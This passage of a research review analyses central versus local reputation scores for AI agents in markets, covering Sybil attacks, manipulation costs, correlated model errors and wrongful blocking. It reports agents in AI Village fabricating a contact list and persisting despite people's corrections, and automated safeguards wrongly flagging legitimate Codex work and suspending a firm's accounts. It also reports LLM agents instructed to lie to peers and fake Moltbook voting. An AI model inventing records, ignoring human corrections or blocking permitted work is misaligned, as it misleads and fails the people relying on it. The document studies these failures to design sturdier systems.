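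Kamvar and colleagues suggest a partial remedy for buyers whose experience differs from everyone else's. A user can mix the network's score with its own rating, for example in equal parts. In the three-user network, A has had no good experience with C, so it would give C a score of 0.1 instead of 0.2. The hospital group could likewise lower the wholesaler's agent in its own ranking.

### The original simulations

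Kamvar and colleagues tested EigenTrust on a simulated network with 63 honest users, three of whom were trusted from the start. They added malicious users, who made up as much as 70% of the network. The malicious users always supplied fake files. They also linked to the best-connected users and answered many requests, which gave them influence out of proportion to their number.

In a simulation where 40% of users were malicious and people chose suppliers at random, about 87% of downloads were fake. With EigenTrust, the figure fell to about 10%, even when the malicious users rated one another highly. Much of the remaining 10% came from honest users, who were set to pass on bad files by mistake 5% of the time. In a separate test, malicious users supplied good files half of the time to build up their scores, and 28% of downloads were fake.

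When everyone downloaded from the highest-scoring supplier, that supplier received more good ratings and then even more requests. Users were then made to choose suppliers in proportion to their scores, with a 10% chance of trying one with a score of zero. This spread requests across more suppliers and gave newcomers a chance without letting through more fake files. A purchasing platform could face the same problem if every buyer's agent ordered from the top-ranked seller.

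The large fall from 87% to 10% was relative to choosing at random. Kamvar and colleagues did not test users who relied only on their own past downloads, so the simulations can't show how much of the improvement came from pooling. File sharing also suits pooling unusually well, because a fake file is fake for everyone who downloads it. The wholesaler's agent, by contrast, can serve one buyer well and another badly.

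### When reports helped more than first-hand experience

Teacy and colleagues compared the two sources when they tested TRAVOS, the model in which a buyer discounts each witness according to how accurate its past reports were. They simulated 101 sellers with reliabilities from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. A buyer estimated each seller's reliability with help from 20 witnesses, and the researchers measured its average error. For comparison, a buyer that always guessed 0.5 would be wrong by about 0.25 on average.

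Accurate witnesses reported what they had seen, noisy ones added random errors, and liars inverted a seller's reliability, reporting 0.9 as 0.1. When half of the witnesses lied, TRAVOS still produced better estimates than always guessing 0.5. When all of them lied, it did worse than guessing, although it recovered somewhat as the buyer learned to ignore them.

Teacy and colleagues then varied how many times the buyer had dealt with each seller. With few dealings, a buyer that combined its own experience with witness reports did about as well as one that used witness reports alone. Estimates based only on the buyer's own experience improved with every dealing. When half of the witnesses lied, adding witness reports temporarily made the buyer's estimates worse than those based on its own experience alone. The buyer had tested each witness only ten times, which was too few to identify all the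 liars. The problem disappeared after 20 tests of each witness.

TRAVOS therefore offers qualified support for pooling. Reports helped a buyer that knew little about a seller but had some evidence about the witnesses. The simulated sellers also never changed their behaviour, which made old reports more useful than they might be in a real market.

Some sellers can supply the reports themselves. *FIRE* (Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt, 2004) combines a buyer's own experience with rules based on the buyer's relationship with the seller, reports from witnesses, and references that the seller collects from past customers. In a later simulation of FIRE with 100 sellers and 500 buyers, buyers that relied on their own experience needed more than 100 interactions to choose reasonably well. Even then, they gained less than buyers that used sellers' references had gained after five.

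References worked well even though sellers showed only their best ones, which probably made the sellers look better than they were. But the simulation assumed that everyone giving a reference was honest, so it shows how much time a buyer can save in an honest market. The TRAVOS tests show how dishonest reports can cancel the benefit.

Later researchers proposed more elaborate ways to weigh advice, and each new method tended to outperform earlier ones in simulations run by its inventors. *Indirect Trust is Simple to Establish* (Parhizkar, Nikravan and Zilles, 2019) compared four existing methods, including TRAVOS, with a simple new one. One buyer took advice about ten sellers from 100 advisers, who distorted their advice in various ways. The paper averaged the results over 100 random sets of sellers.

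TRAVOS did about as well on average as a later method whose inventors had reported that it did better than TRAVOS. For any two methods, either could do better, depending on the set of sellers. This casts doubt on rankings from any single simulated market, probably including some of the older results described here.

The simple method also did about as well as the best of the others. It takes a weighted average of the advice, then reduces each adviser's weight according to how wrong the advice was. Suppose one adviser gives a seller 0.9, another gives it 0.2, and both start with equal weight, so the buyer's estimate is 0.55. If the seller then fails an order, the first adviser loses more weight because its advice was further from the truth. With a typical setting for how quickly weights change, the estimate falls to 0.42, and a second failure lowers it to 0.32.

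The buyer weights each adviser separately for each seller, so it can trust an adviser about one seller and ignore the same adviser about another. Parhizkar and colleagues left EigenTrust out of their comparison partly because it assumes that an adviser is equally reliable about everyone. Their results show that a buyer can weigh advice well without a complicated formula. Because they made the buyer choose sellers on advice alone, the results don't show when a buyer should prefer its own experience.

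### Experiments with language-model agents

Language-model agents can share reports in ordinary language as well as counts of good and bad outcomes. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such reports help agents cooperate. The study used 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini, some instructed to pursue their own interests and others to help the group.

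The agents played three games in which an agent could gain by letting others down. In the first, the prisoner's dilemma, two agents earned 3 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if neither did. If only one cooperated, it earned nothing and the other earned 5. In the second game, agents decided whether to join a programme to save electricity. In the third, an investor gave money to a partner, who could share the profits as promised or keep more.

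After each encounter, the agents wrote a description of their partner and scored the partner from −1 to 1. They could also pass on gossip, which changed the listener's score for the agent being discussed. They used the scores to decide whom to deal with again. The researchers ran each game five times under four arrangements and measured cooperation over the last five rounds.

| Arrangement | Prisoner's dilemma | Saving electricity | Investment |
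|---|---|---|---|
| Reputations and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputations without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip without reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Reputations based on first-hand experience greatly increased cooperation. Adding gossip raised it by only two to four more percentage points, which is within the variation between runs. The main result also held for the prisoner's dilemma on two other language models. Cooperation reached 95% on both with the full system, compared with 10% and 25% without it.

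This is evidence that agents need some record of one another, but only weak evidence that sharing it helps. Gossip could add little because cooperation was already at 81% to 96% without it. The group also had only 20 agents. If each agent met a random other agent every round, it would meet any particular one about once every 19 rounds. In a market of 1,000 agents, that would be about once every 999 rounds, so reports from others would matter much more.

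About 90% of the gossip in the electricity game was positive. Praise can help an agent find a good partner, but it does little to warn others about a bad one. Ren and colleagues did not compare gossip with a central score. Each agent also kept a view of its own reputation and could drop partners it distrusted, so the experiment doesn't show which of these features raised cooperation most.

Li and colleagues tested RAPS, their system in which agents work together on a task and each agent rates the others. Five agents answered 153 multiple-choice questions from a general-knowledge benchmark. The researchers told some agents to lie and compared the system's accuracy with and without reputations.

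| Agents instructed to lie | Accuracy with reputations | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|
| None of 5 | 88.2% | 86.9% |
| 1 of 5 | 87.6% | 83.7% |
| 2 of 5 | 84.3% | 69.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 83.0% | 33.3% |
| 5 of 10 | 86.3% | 53.6% |

With no liars, reputations improved the result by two questions out of 153, which could easily be chance. With three liars among five agents, they improved it by 76 questions. A reputation system evidently helps far more when some agents are dishonest, and it can work even when most agents are dishonest.

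RAPS lets agents ask one another for reports, but Li and colleagues did not test the system with the reports switched off and the agents' own ratings left on. The step-by-step procedure in their paper includes only first-hand ratings. The improvement may therefore have come entirely from agents checking the work they received. They also did not separately test agents that gave good answers but lied about their peers.

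In both experiments, agents that kept records of one another did much better than agents that kept none. Sharing those records added little in one experiment, and its effect was not measured in the other. Neither experiment involved a large market of strangers, where the case for pooling is strongest.

### When a buyer should pool

Pooling reports reduces the error a buyer makes when it has few orders of its own to judge a seller by. It can also add error, because the seller may treat other buyers differently. A buyer should pool when doing so removes more error than it adds.

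Suppose a seller fills a share *p* of one buyer's orders. After *n* orders, the buyer's own success rate typically differs from *p* by

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

A very large pool of honest reports has almost no random error, but if the share of orders the seller fills for other buyers differs by *d* from the share it fills for this buyer, the pool is wrong by *d* however many reports it contains. The buyer's own record becomes the better guide once *n* exceeds *p*(1 − *p*)/*d*². The table gives this threshold for a seller that fills 80% of the buyer's orders.

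| Share of other buyers' orders filled | Difference | Orders after which the buyer's own record is better |
|---|---|---|
| 82% | 0.02 | 400 |
| 85% | 0.05 | 64 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 16 |
| 100% | 0.20 | 4 |

A buyer that places one order a week would benefit from the pool for more than seven years in the first row but only a month in the last row. The wholesaler's agent is a more extreme case. It fills half of the hospital group's large orders and all of the care homes' small ones, so *p* and *d* are both 0.5. From the second large order onwards, the hospital group's own record is typically a better guide than any number of reports from care homes.

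The hospital group would still gain from the reports of other bulk buyers. A central scorer could keep separate scores for large and small orders, so that it pools those reports without including the care homes' reports. Chishti and colleagues similarly propose separate scores for debugging and security audits. A buyer can also combine its own record with the pooled reports, giving the pool less weight as its record grows.

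Sellers' agents can also change overnight when their owners update the model or its instructions. Suppose an agent has filled 95% of 2,000 orders from 50 buyers, and an update then lowers its success rate to 70%. If each buyer places one order in the following week, the agent fills about 35 of the 50, but its combined record drops only to 94.4%.

The scorer would detect the change quickly from the same reports if it looked at that week alone. An agent that was still 95% reliable would fail only two or three of 50 orders, whereas this one fails 15. A single buyer would have just one new order to judge by. Pooling therefore helps the scorer detect a faulty update when the reports are recent, but including old reports can hide the change. Reports should record which version of the agent handled the order, so that the scorer can start a new count after each update. Where owners don't announce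 updates, the scorer has to give recent reports more weight.

Pooling also adds less when buyers check work with the same language model and so share its blind spots. When the errors of any two checkers have a correlation of *r*, the reports of *k* checkers contain about as much information as

*k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent reports. With a correlation of 0.2, 100 reports are worth about five independent ones, and no number of further reports can raise that above five. A score based on 100 reports could then look far more certain than it is.

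This problem arises when a model has to judge quality, and it matters much less for the purchasing network, where staff can count boxes as they arrive. For work that only a model can check, a few reports from different kinds of checker may be more useful than hundreds from the same kind.

Pooled reports help most when a buyer, such as a care home, is choosing a new glove supplier. They help the hospital group less when it reorders from a bulk supplier it has used every week for a year, unless that supplier has recently updated its agent.

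## Which kind of score is harder to manipulate?

Pooling works best when buyers report honestly. But once scores determine who wins orders, sellers gain by raising their own scores and lowering their rivals'. The table lists the main ways to do this and which kind of score is harder to manipulate in each case.

| Form of manipulation | What happens | Which score resists it better |
|---|---|---|
| Sybil identities | One party creates many identities that praise its agent | Local |
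| Returning under a new name | An agent with a bad record registers again as a stranger | Central, if the scorer checks who owns each name |
| Mutual praise | Separately owned agents agree to rate one another highly | Local |
| False accusation | A rival reports failures that never happened | Local |
| Betrayal after a good record | An agent behaves well until an order is worth cheating on | Central deters it better, but neither prevents the first loss |

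### Three honest agents and a crowd of fakes

EigenTrust reserves a fixed share of trust, *a*, for a chosen starting group. Suppose the designers don't want to favour anyone, so they spread the fixed share equally over all identities. Three honest agents rate only one another, and *k* fake identities also rate only one another. Ratings carry no trust between the two groups, so if *F* is the fakes' share of all trust,

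*F* = (1 − *a*) × *F* + *a* × *k*/(3 + *k*).

This simplifies to *F* = *k*/(3 + *k*), whatever the size of the fixed share *a*. Two fakes hold 40% of all trust, and 27 hold 90%. Spreading the fixed share this way makes the random walk behind the scores restart regularly at a random identity, so an attacker with more identities gets more of the restarts. Liu, Parkes and Seuken call this effect "restart-capture" in *Personalized Hitting Time for Informative Trust Mechanisms Despite Sybils* (2016).

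An attacker usually wants one agent at the top of the list. Two fakes aren't enough, because each would hold 20%, the same as an honest agent. But suppose 26 of the 27 fakes rate only the remaining one, and it rates them all equally in return. When *a* is 0.2, that one fake holds about 40%, while each honest agent holds 3.3%.

If the fixed share goes only to the three honest agents, the last term of the equation disappears, and the fakes get nothing as long as they don't fool the honest agents. But someone must choose whom to trust first. If 5% of each honest agent's ratings go to the fakes, the fakes end up with about 17% of all trust when *a* is 0.2, because they never pass any back. That figure is the same for two fakes or 2,000. Raising *a* to 0.5 cuts it to about 5%, but the scores then depend more on the designers' choice of whom to trust first and less on the agents' experience.

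### Why the judge's viewpoint matters

In 2005, Cheng and Friedman proved that any nontrivial symmetric score is open to Sybil attacks. A score is symmetric if it stays the same when the agents swap names, and trivial if, for example, it gives every agent the same value. A nontrivial score therefore needs a starting point to resist these attacks.

Suppose an attacker copies the honest network, creating one fake for each honest agent and the same ratings between the fakes. A symmetric score, which ignores agents' names, must rate each fake the same as its original, so one of the attacker's agents ties for first place. According to Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, no symmetric score can fully protect the ranking, even if each attacker may add only one identity.

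This result need not apply to a score computed from one buyer's viewpoint, because the buyer knows which agents it has dealt with itself. The copied network has no link to the buyer, so it earns no trust. One such method, maximum flow, treats each rating as a pipe of limited width and measures how much trust can flow from the buyer to a seller. Fake agents can rate each other highly, but all their trust must come through links from honest agents. *AgentValve* (2026) uses this property to limit the payments that agents authorise.

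Maximum flow stops an attacker from raising its own score with fakes, but Loiseau notes that it doesn't fully protect the ranking. An attacker can still rise in the ranking by weakening a rival whose trust flows through the attacker. PathRank, which uses the shortest chain of trust from the buyer, protects both the score and the ranking.

The operator of a shared platform could run these calculations for every buyer. Each agent would then have many scores instead of one central score, but the operator could still use the whole network's records. *MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) conjectures that no decentralised reputation system can be generalisable, trustless and Sybil-resistant at once. EigenTrust with a chosen starting group is not trustless, since everyone must trust whoever chose the group. A buyer's own score is not generalisable, since it may not suit anyone else.

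Local scores can also be manipulated. Liu and colleagues showed that an attacker can gain from one fake agent under a personalised version of PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages. They proposed a score equal to the chance that a random walk starting at the buyer reaches an agent before the walk ends. What happens after the walk arrives doesn't affect this chance, so fakes add nothing to the agent's score.

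Seuken and Parkes found a weakness in systems that track how much work each participant gives and receives (*On the Sybil-Proofness of Accounting Mechanisms*, 2011). An agent does ten units of work for a buyer, then vouches for a fake participant that has done none. When the buyer works for the fake, this uses up the fake's credit but not the agent's, so the agent can vouch for another fake and repeat the process. Under a few reasonable assumptions, every such system that gives weight to other participants' reports has this weakness. A purchasing platform would face the same problem if it gave credit to any new customer that an existing one recommended.

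### What an attack would cost

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) estimates the cost of manipulating several scores. It uses data on 66 million payments, worth $6.1 million in total, that agents made through the web payment system x402 between March and August 2026. The researchers did the work at Circle, which issues the digital currency used for most of these payments.

The method uses evidence from customers that share a seller with the buyer. Suppose the hospital group and the care homes both pay the same haulier, and the care homes also pay a glove maker that the hospital group has never used. The care homes' payments to the glove maker then count as evidence for it, up to a limit set by what they have paid the haulier. A fake customer must spend real money with the haulier before its payments to another seller count. If an attacker spends $100 this way, the seller it is promoting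 can't score above 100, however many fake customers share the spending.

The researchers calculated the minimum an attacker would have to spend to reach a given rank with all of 813 buyers, who had spent a total of $41,331. They also checked how often each score gave the top rank to the new seller that a buyer paid next.

| Basis of the score | Same score for every buyer? | Cost of first place | Cost of a place in the top 25 | Buyer's next seller ranked first |
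|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of customers | Yes | $217,539 | $310 | 3.7% |
| Spending by customers who share a seller with the buyer | No | $0.02 | $0.02 | 12.1% |
| Number of customers who share a seller with the buyer | No | $358 | $50 | 23.2% |
| Maximum flow | No | $4,673 | $898 | 4.8% |
| Amplified flow | No | $8,259 | $554 | 22.8% |

The amplified version of maximum flow lets several customers reuse the buyer's spending as evidence, so it can separate sellers that plain maximum flow would leave tied. It predicted purchases about as well as counting shared customers did, but reaching first place cost 23 times as much as it did under that count.

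The local score based on spending was the easiest to manipulate, because it counted money that an attacker's fake customers paid to the attacker's own seller. Reaching first place in the central count cost the most, because the leading seller had so many customers, but reaching the top 25 cost only $310. A score is therefore better protected when false evidence is expensive to produce, which a local viewpoint alone doesn't ensure.

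The flow scores have limits too. Winning over only the largest buyer would cost about $290, or 2.3% of what that buyer had spent. The guarantee also holds only if no honest customer has ever paid the attacker's seller. The wholesaler's agent has eight months of real customers, so the guarantee wouldn't cover it. The test rated scores by how well they predicted buyers' choices, which may reflect a seller's popularity more than its quality.

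### Why cheap names hurt newcomers

An agent with 10 good orders and 20 bad ones scores 11/32, or 0.34, under the beta formula. If it registers again under a new name, it scores 0.5. Any system that scores newcomers above its worst members gives those members a reason to do this.

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, modelled this problem with many players who meet at random, can change identity and occasionally make mistakes. Cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established players. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable arrangement in the model sustains significantly more cooperation.

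Suppose a new seller earns $20 less than an established one on each of its first 30 orders. Changing names then costs $600, so cheating a buyer out of $500 and starting again doesn't pay. But every honest newcomer also loses $600, which is the social cost in the paper's title.

Friedman and Resnick also discuss entry fees, which let buyers trust newcomers at once but keep out those who expect to earn little. Another option is a free name that its holder can't replace. A platform can get a similar effect by tying each agent to a verified company. Microsoft's toolkit, for example, starts agents at 500, so an agent with a score of 310 would gain 190 points by registering again unless the registry used the agent's sponsor to link it to its earlier record.

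A central body has the advantage here because separate buyers can't easily tell when two names belong to one owner. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) cites Douceur's finding that systems without a central authority to vouch for identities can't prevent Sybil attacks except under unrealistic assumptions. That authority doesn't have to compute scores, so the four companies in the purchasing network could share a register of owners and still judge one another's agents separately.

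### Praise, accusations and betrayal

Verified identities don't prevent mutual praise, because the agents do belong to different companies. A simple central average counts their praise like anyone else's. A local judge can compare the praise with its own orders, as in TRAVOS, where a stranger's report of 500 good orders counted as about one. But a single buyer may not notice that the same eight sellers always praise one another, so a central body can look for such groups and warn buyers.

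A false accuser has to convince only one scorer to harm a competitor's central score. With Liu and colleagues' random-walk score, the damage depends on how much each buyer trusts the accuser. If a buyer scores the accuser at 0.1, and the accuser's own ratings had given the competitor 0.5, withdrawing those ratings can lower the competitor's score with that buyer by at most 0.05.

A scorer can also penalize agents for making accusations. Prost gives the example of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, where users lose one reputation point when they vote down an answer. This discourages unfair criticism, but also fair criticism.

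A central score deters a planned betrayal better than local scores do, because a cheat has more to lose. Suppose a seller expects $2,000 in future profit from each of 50 buyers. If scores are local and only the victim stops buying, cheating one buyer is profitable when it gains more than $2,000. If a central score leads all 50 to stop, the gain must exceed $100,000. But a seller that cheats all 50 in the same week loses all of them under either kind of score, so cheating is again profitable when it gains more than $2,000 per buyer.

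Loiseau describes a similar comparison in a repeated game with random partners, where a player who cheats gains more now but loses future cooperation. When everyone knows each player's reputation, cooperation is stable if players value the next round at least half as much as the present one. If 20 players remember only their own encounters, he says it is sufficient for them to value the next round about 97% as much. The advantage of shared reputations depends on prompt and truthful reports.

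Attackers can also combine these methods, so a defence against only one may fail. Prost proposes ranking authors by the lowest of several signals instead of the average, so that inflating one signal doesn't help an author who is weak on another. Nobody has yet built the full system. In simulations on artificial data, fake identities, collusion rings and floods of generated papers lost rank once the attacks grew beyond a small size. However, honest authors' ranks followed the quality of their work less closely.

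### What real ratings look like

Ratings by people do not reliably show what went wrong. Prost cites research on eBay which found that feedback was overwhelmingly positive, largely reciprocal, and biased by fear of retaliation. A buyer who expects a bad rating in return may choose not to leave feedback. High scores on such a marketplace can therefore hide failures even when nobody has created a fake account.

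Votes by AI agents also lean towards praise. *Form Without Function* (2026) examined Moltbook, a social network whose members are agents, and found that downvotes came to barely 0.6% of upvotes. On Reddit, downvotes typically make up 10–20% of votes. More than half of Moltbook posts and 97.3% of comments received no upvotes, and the votes didn't reflect the quality of the posts. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found groups of puppet accounts and bots on Moltbook, and describes a coordinated campaign to mint a digital token as the clearest case of financial manipulation there.

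The most detailed evidence comes from ERC-8004, an open registry whose readers do their own scoring. Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers as coordinated when the money in their accounts traced back to the same source.

| Blockchain | Reviewers flagged | Feedback flagged | Rated agents with no feedback left after removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 73.5% | 41.4% | 15.8% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 59.2% | 96.3% | 77.9% |
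| Base | 90.6% | 92.6% | 86.8% |

Shared funding doesn't prove shared control, because unrelated customers of one currency exchange might receive their first money from the same account. The method may therefore flag some honest reviewers. But other evidence also casts doubt on the feedback. At least 98.7% of feedback on each blockchain came with no proof of a payment or a task. On Base, 93.8% of reviewers had never sent the kind of payment customers normally use to pay these agents, and one reviewer had rated the same agent 1,181 times.

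False feedback was also very cheap. For the median agent, one extra top rating, costing between about a quarter of a cent and six cents, was enough to raise the average to 90 out of 100. A plain average with no limit on values is even easier to manipulate, since a single extreme rating could lower even the most-rated agent, with 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, to zero. Xiong and colleagues recommend using a median, limiting rating values and each reviewer's influence, and requiring evidence of a real transaction.

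A buyer could use local scoring to filter out false reports, reading only feedback from reviewers it trusts, as the registry's designers intended. It would still need honest reports about the agents it wants to score, and on Base, removing the flagged reviewers would leave it with feedback on only about 13% of the rated agents.

### When the scorer has something to gain

The scorer can also distort a score, either to favour its own business or because someone pays it. A central scorer is a more valuable target for bribery than a local one. If a better score would bring a seller $200 in extra profit from each of 1,000 buyers, corrupting the one scorer they all use is worth up to $200,000 to the seller, compared with $200 for corrupting one buyer's own judgement.

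Christiano (2016), in *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems*, observes that many reputation systems protect themselves partly by keeping their algorithms secret. Secrecy makes it harder for sellers to cheat, but also harder for outsiders to notice when the scorer favours a particular seller.

Credit ratings show how ordinary fees can create a similar problem without a bribe. Investors once paid agencies such as Moody's to rate bonds, but since the 1970s the companies and banks that issue the bonds have paid for most ratings, so an agency that gives a low rating risks losing a customer. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the main agencies gave their highest rating to many mortgage-backed securities that they later downgraded sharply. The fees were probably not the only cause, since the agencies also relied on poor models and data.

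Supporters of competing scorers reply that buyers will abandon a scorer that inflates its customers' scores, for example if agents it scores at 0.9 fill only 70% of their orders. This check should work better for gloves than for bonds, because a buyer can count the boxes of gloves within days, while a bond may take years to default. It also requires scorers to publish how often agents at each score fail.

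The objection is that sellers can shop around for the highest score. A bond issuer, for example, could ask several rating agencies for a preliminary view and then hire the one with the most favorable view. This can inflate scores even if every scorer is honest. Suppose a seller fills 80% of its orders, and each scorer's estimate of that rate is typically off by 5 percentage points in either direction, independently of the others. If the seller shows buyers only the highest of three scores, that score will average about 84%. With ten scores, the highest will average about 88%.

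Competition restrains scorers only if the rated party can't choose among them. Hood's proposal is modeled on credit bureaus, where the lender picks the bureau and the borrower can't hide a bad report. Chishti and colleagues suggest randomly assigning the people or programs that check agents' work, so that an agent can't arrange for a friendly checker. A platform could also assign scorers to sellers at random and pay the scorers from a common fund.

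## What happens when a central score is wrong?

Even an honest, impartial scorer makes mistakes. When harmful agents are rare, most of those mistakes affect agents that did nothing wrong. Suppose a platform has 100,000 agents, 100 of them harmful, and its detector catches 95% of the harmful agents and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would miss 5 harmful agents and flag 999 harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
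|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful agents | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless agents | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| All agents | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 flags, or 8.7%, are correct. An operator that suspended every flagged agent would suspend more than ten harmless agents for each harmful one. Catching all 100 harmful agents would raise the share of correct flags only to 9.1%. For about half the flags to be correct, the share of harmless agents that the detector flags would have to fall to 0.1%.

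A second detector can remove most of the false flags if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. If it also has the same error rates, both detectors will flag about 90 harmful agents and 10 harmless ones. Nine in ten of the remaining flags will be right, but the platform will miss about ten harmful agents instead of five. If the second detector repeats the first one's mistakes, all 999 harmless agents stay on the list.

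A hospital group that ran the first detector itself would get the same proportion of wrong flags, but a harmless seller it flagged would lose only one customer.

### Five judges or one

Suppose five buyers judge the same agent. Each is wrong 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If they vote, the majority is wrong only when at least three of them err, which has a probability of

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086,

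or just under 1%. A single central judge with the same error rate is wrong 10% of the time, and every buyer acts on the mistake at once.

This comparison makes local judgement look better than it is, because buyers who judge for themselves don't usually vote. Each acts on its own verdict, so each still wrongly refuses a sound agent 10% of the time. The agent benefits from having five separate judges, because all five will refuse it only once in 100,000 times. To get the error rate below 1%, somebody has to collect the five verdicts, and a central scorer could get five verdicts itself by running five different checks.

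Both benefits shrink when the judges tend to make the same mistakes. *Unanimously Bullish*, a study of stock-trading signals from language models, represents this with a hidden error rate that varies from case to case, so in some cases every judge is likely to be wrong. The table applies this error model to the five buyers.

| Correlation between errors | Majority wrong | All five wrong |
|---|---|---|
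| 0 | 0.9% | 0.001% |
| 0.1 | 2.9% | 0.06% |
| 0.2 | 4.8% | 0.3% |
| 0.39 | 7.4% | 1.4% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

*Unanimously Bullish* (2026) proves that when three judges are each right more than half the time, their majority vote gets steadily less accurate as the correlation between their errors rises, until it is no better than one judge. The three models in the study came close to that limit, with an error correlation of 0.96. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with the 64.9% expected from independent judges.

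### When judges share a model or a record

The 0.39 in the table comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), in which nine models from seven developers judged how pairs of sentences were logically related. The majority answer was right on 72.0% of 1,000 questions, whereas independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if they were independent, and their unanimous answers were wrong 9.1% of the time. Using models from different developers did little to help, since the three most closely correlated pairs of models each came from two developers.

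*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that models may fail together simply because some questions are hard, so any measure of excess agreement depends on the baseline. Kohli adjusted for difficulty, measured by disagreement among 100 human annotators, and found that it explained only 6.8% of the shortfall, or 13.5% with a finer grouping of the questions.

The models Kohli tested are no longer the best available, but better models' errors may not be more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that more accurate models had more closely correlated errors, even across companies. The paper also simulated a job market in which each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about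 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been poor candidates, but a sound seller could face similar odds of being rejected by all 20 buyers if they relied on similar models.

The same simulations give some support to central scoring. Employers hired the best applicants when they used the latest models, which were more accurate but also more correlated than a random selection of models. Buyers might likewise do better with one very good scorer than with many mediocre ones. However, *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises a result by Kleinberg and Raghavan in which a shared scoring rule looks best to each decision-maker but can leave everyone worse off than noisier, independent judgements would.

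Different models can still make the same mistake if they read the same bad record. Reid and colleagues describe four agents, including OpenAI's o3 and two Claude models, organising an event in AI Village, a public experiment. One agent invented a list of 93 contacts. Another created an empty file with the list's name, which the agents then treated as proof that the list existed. They searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real.

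A lawsuit alleges that a bad record caused much greater damage to a business. According to OODA Loop, the US media company MeetingTV claims that an AI error led the security firm Koi Security to link it to a hostile network. MeetingTV also alleges that its web domains were blocked after Koi's report (AI Incident Database, 2026). Koi reportedly removed the reference after finding no evidence for the connection. If the allegation is true, every company that relied on the report repeated the same mistake, even if their decisions looked independent.

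### The Cloudflare outage of November 2025

Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, scores each request for how likely it is to come from a bot, or automated program. Website owners can block requests that score badly. The score doesn't measure whether an AI agent does its job or keeps its promises, but it is a central score that many organisations act on. The scoring system failed on 18 November 2025, and Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account the same day.

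The scoring model needs a file that lists the traits to look for in each request. Every five minutes, software built a new version of this file from a database and sent it to every machine on the network. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the database's permissions. The query that produced the file then picked up a second set of tables, so it listed traits more than once. The file normally held about 60 traits, and the machines could accept at most 200. The new file exceeded that limit, and by 11:28 visitors to customers' websites were seeing errors.

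Engineers were updating the database gradually, so some versions of the file were good and others bad. The network failed, recovered and failed again, which led staff to suspect an attack. By coincidence, Cloudflare's status page, which ran on other companies' systems, went down as well.

The effect on customers depended on which version of Cloudflare's traffic-handling software they used. The newer version crashed when it read the file, so visitors got an error page. The older version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. Websites that used the score to block bots turned away large numbers of real visitors, while websites that didn't use it in their rules were unaffected.

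At 13:05, engineers reduced the damage by switching two internal services to an earlier version of the software. At 14:24, they stopped the system from producing new files and confirmed that an old one worked. By 14:30 they had sent a good file across the network and most traffic was flowing, although the last services didn't recover until 17:06.

A trust score for agents would also have to reach many relying parties quickly, so a bad update could spread just as fast. The zeros are more worrying than the crashes because a zero, unlike an error page, looks like a judgement. In Hood's proposed format for agent scores, a total of 0 means that the agent is untrustworthy and that buyers should treat it as if it no longer existed. The format has a separate empty value for parts of a score that nobody has calculated, and a missing total needs to be just as easy to tell apart from a total of 0.

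Recovery could also take longer with agents. Cloudflare scores each request afresh, so a good file was enough to correct the scores. If a fault set every total in Microsoft's toolkit to zero, the system would revoke every agent's credentials, and correcting the scores alone would not restore the credentials. Limiting how many agents the system could block at once would contain the damage.

### Agents wrongly restricted in 2026

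The closest case involving AI agents is Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. An automated classifier looks for suspicious cyber activity and sends flagged requests to a model with weaker cyber skills. After repeated flags, the system can send every request from an account to the weaker model. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), a guide on a developer's blog, cites dozens of reports of legitimate programming work being flagged.

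In *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI expected the restrictions to affect only a very small share of traffic. Dozens of reports can't show whether that was right. Even if it was, a system can flag about 1% of agents and still be wrong about most of them, as the detector with 1,094 flags illustrates. OpenAI also planned to check individual requests instead of whole accounts in most cases, so each mistake would affect fewer requests.

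Central systems have wrongly blocked people's accounts too. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026) describes how Anthropic's automated safeguards suspended more than 60 accounts at Belo, a financial technology company in Argentina. Employees lost access to important workflows and data until Anthropic restored the accounts. Individual websites make similar mistakes on a smaller scale. Parvez (2026), in *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*, notes that they may block an agent after mistaking it for a scraper, a program that copies a site's content.

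### How a low score confirms itself

A restriction can produce the evidence that seems to justify it. If a coding agent has to use a weaker model, its work may get worse, which would lower any score that counts quality. More often, an agent with a low score gets less work and so has fewer chances to raise its score. This loop could occur under Hood's draft, which lets buyers deny permissions to low-scoring agents and raises an agent's score for a long, clean record.

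Suppose buyers share one score, calculated with the beta formula, and stop ordering from any agent whose score falls below 0.5. The score falls below 0.5 as soon as an agent's failures outnumber its successes. A sound agent that fills 95% of its orders has a 0.05/0.95, or 5.3%, chance of ever being cut off. If it is cut off, this nearly always happens after its first order. A bad agent that fills 70% of its orders has a 0.30/0.70, or 43%, chance of ever being cut off.

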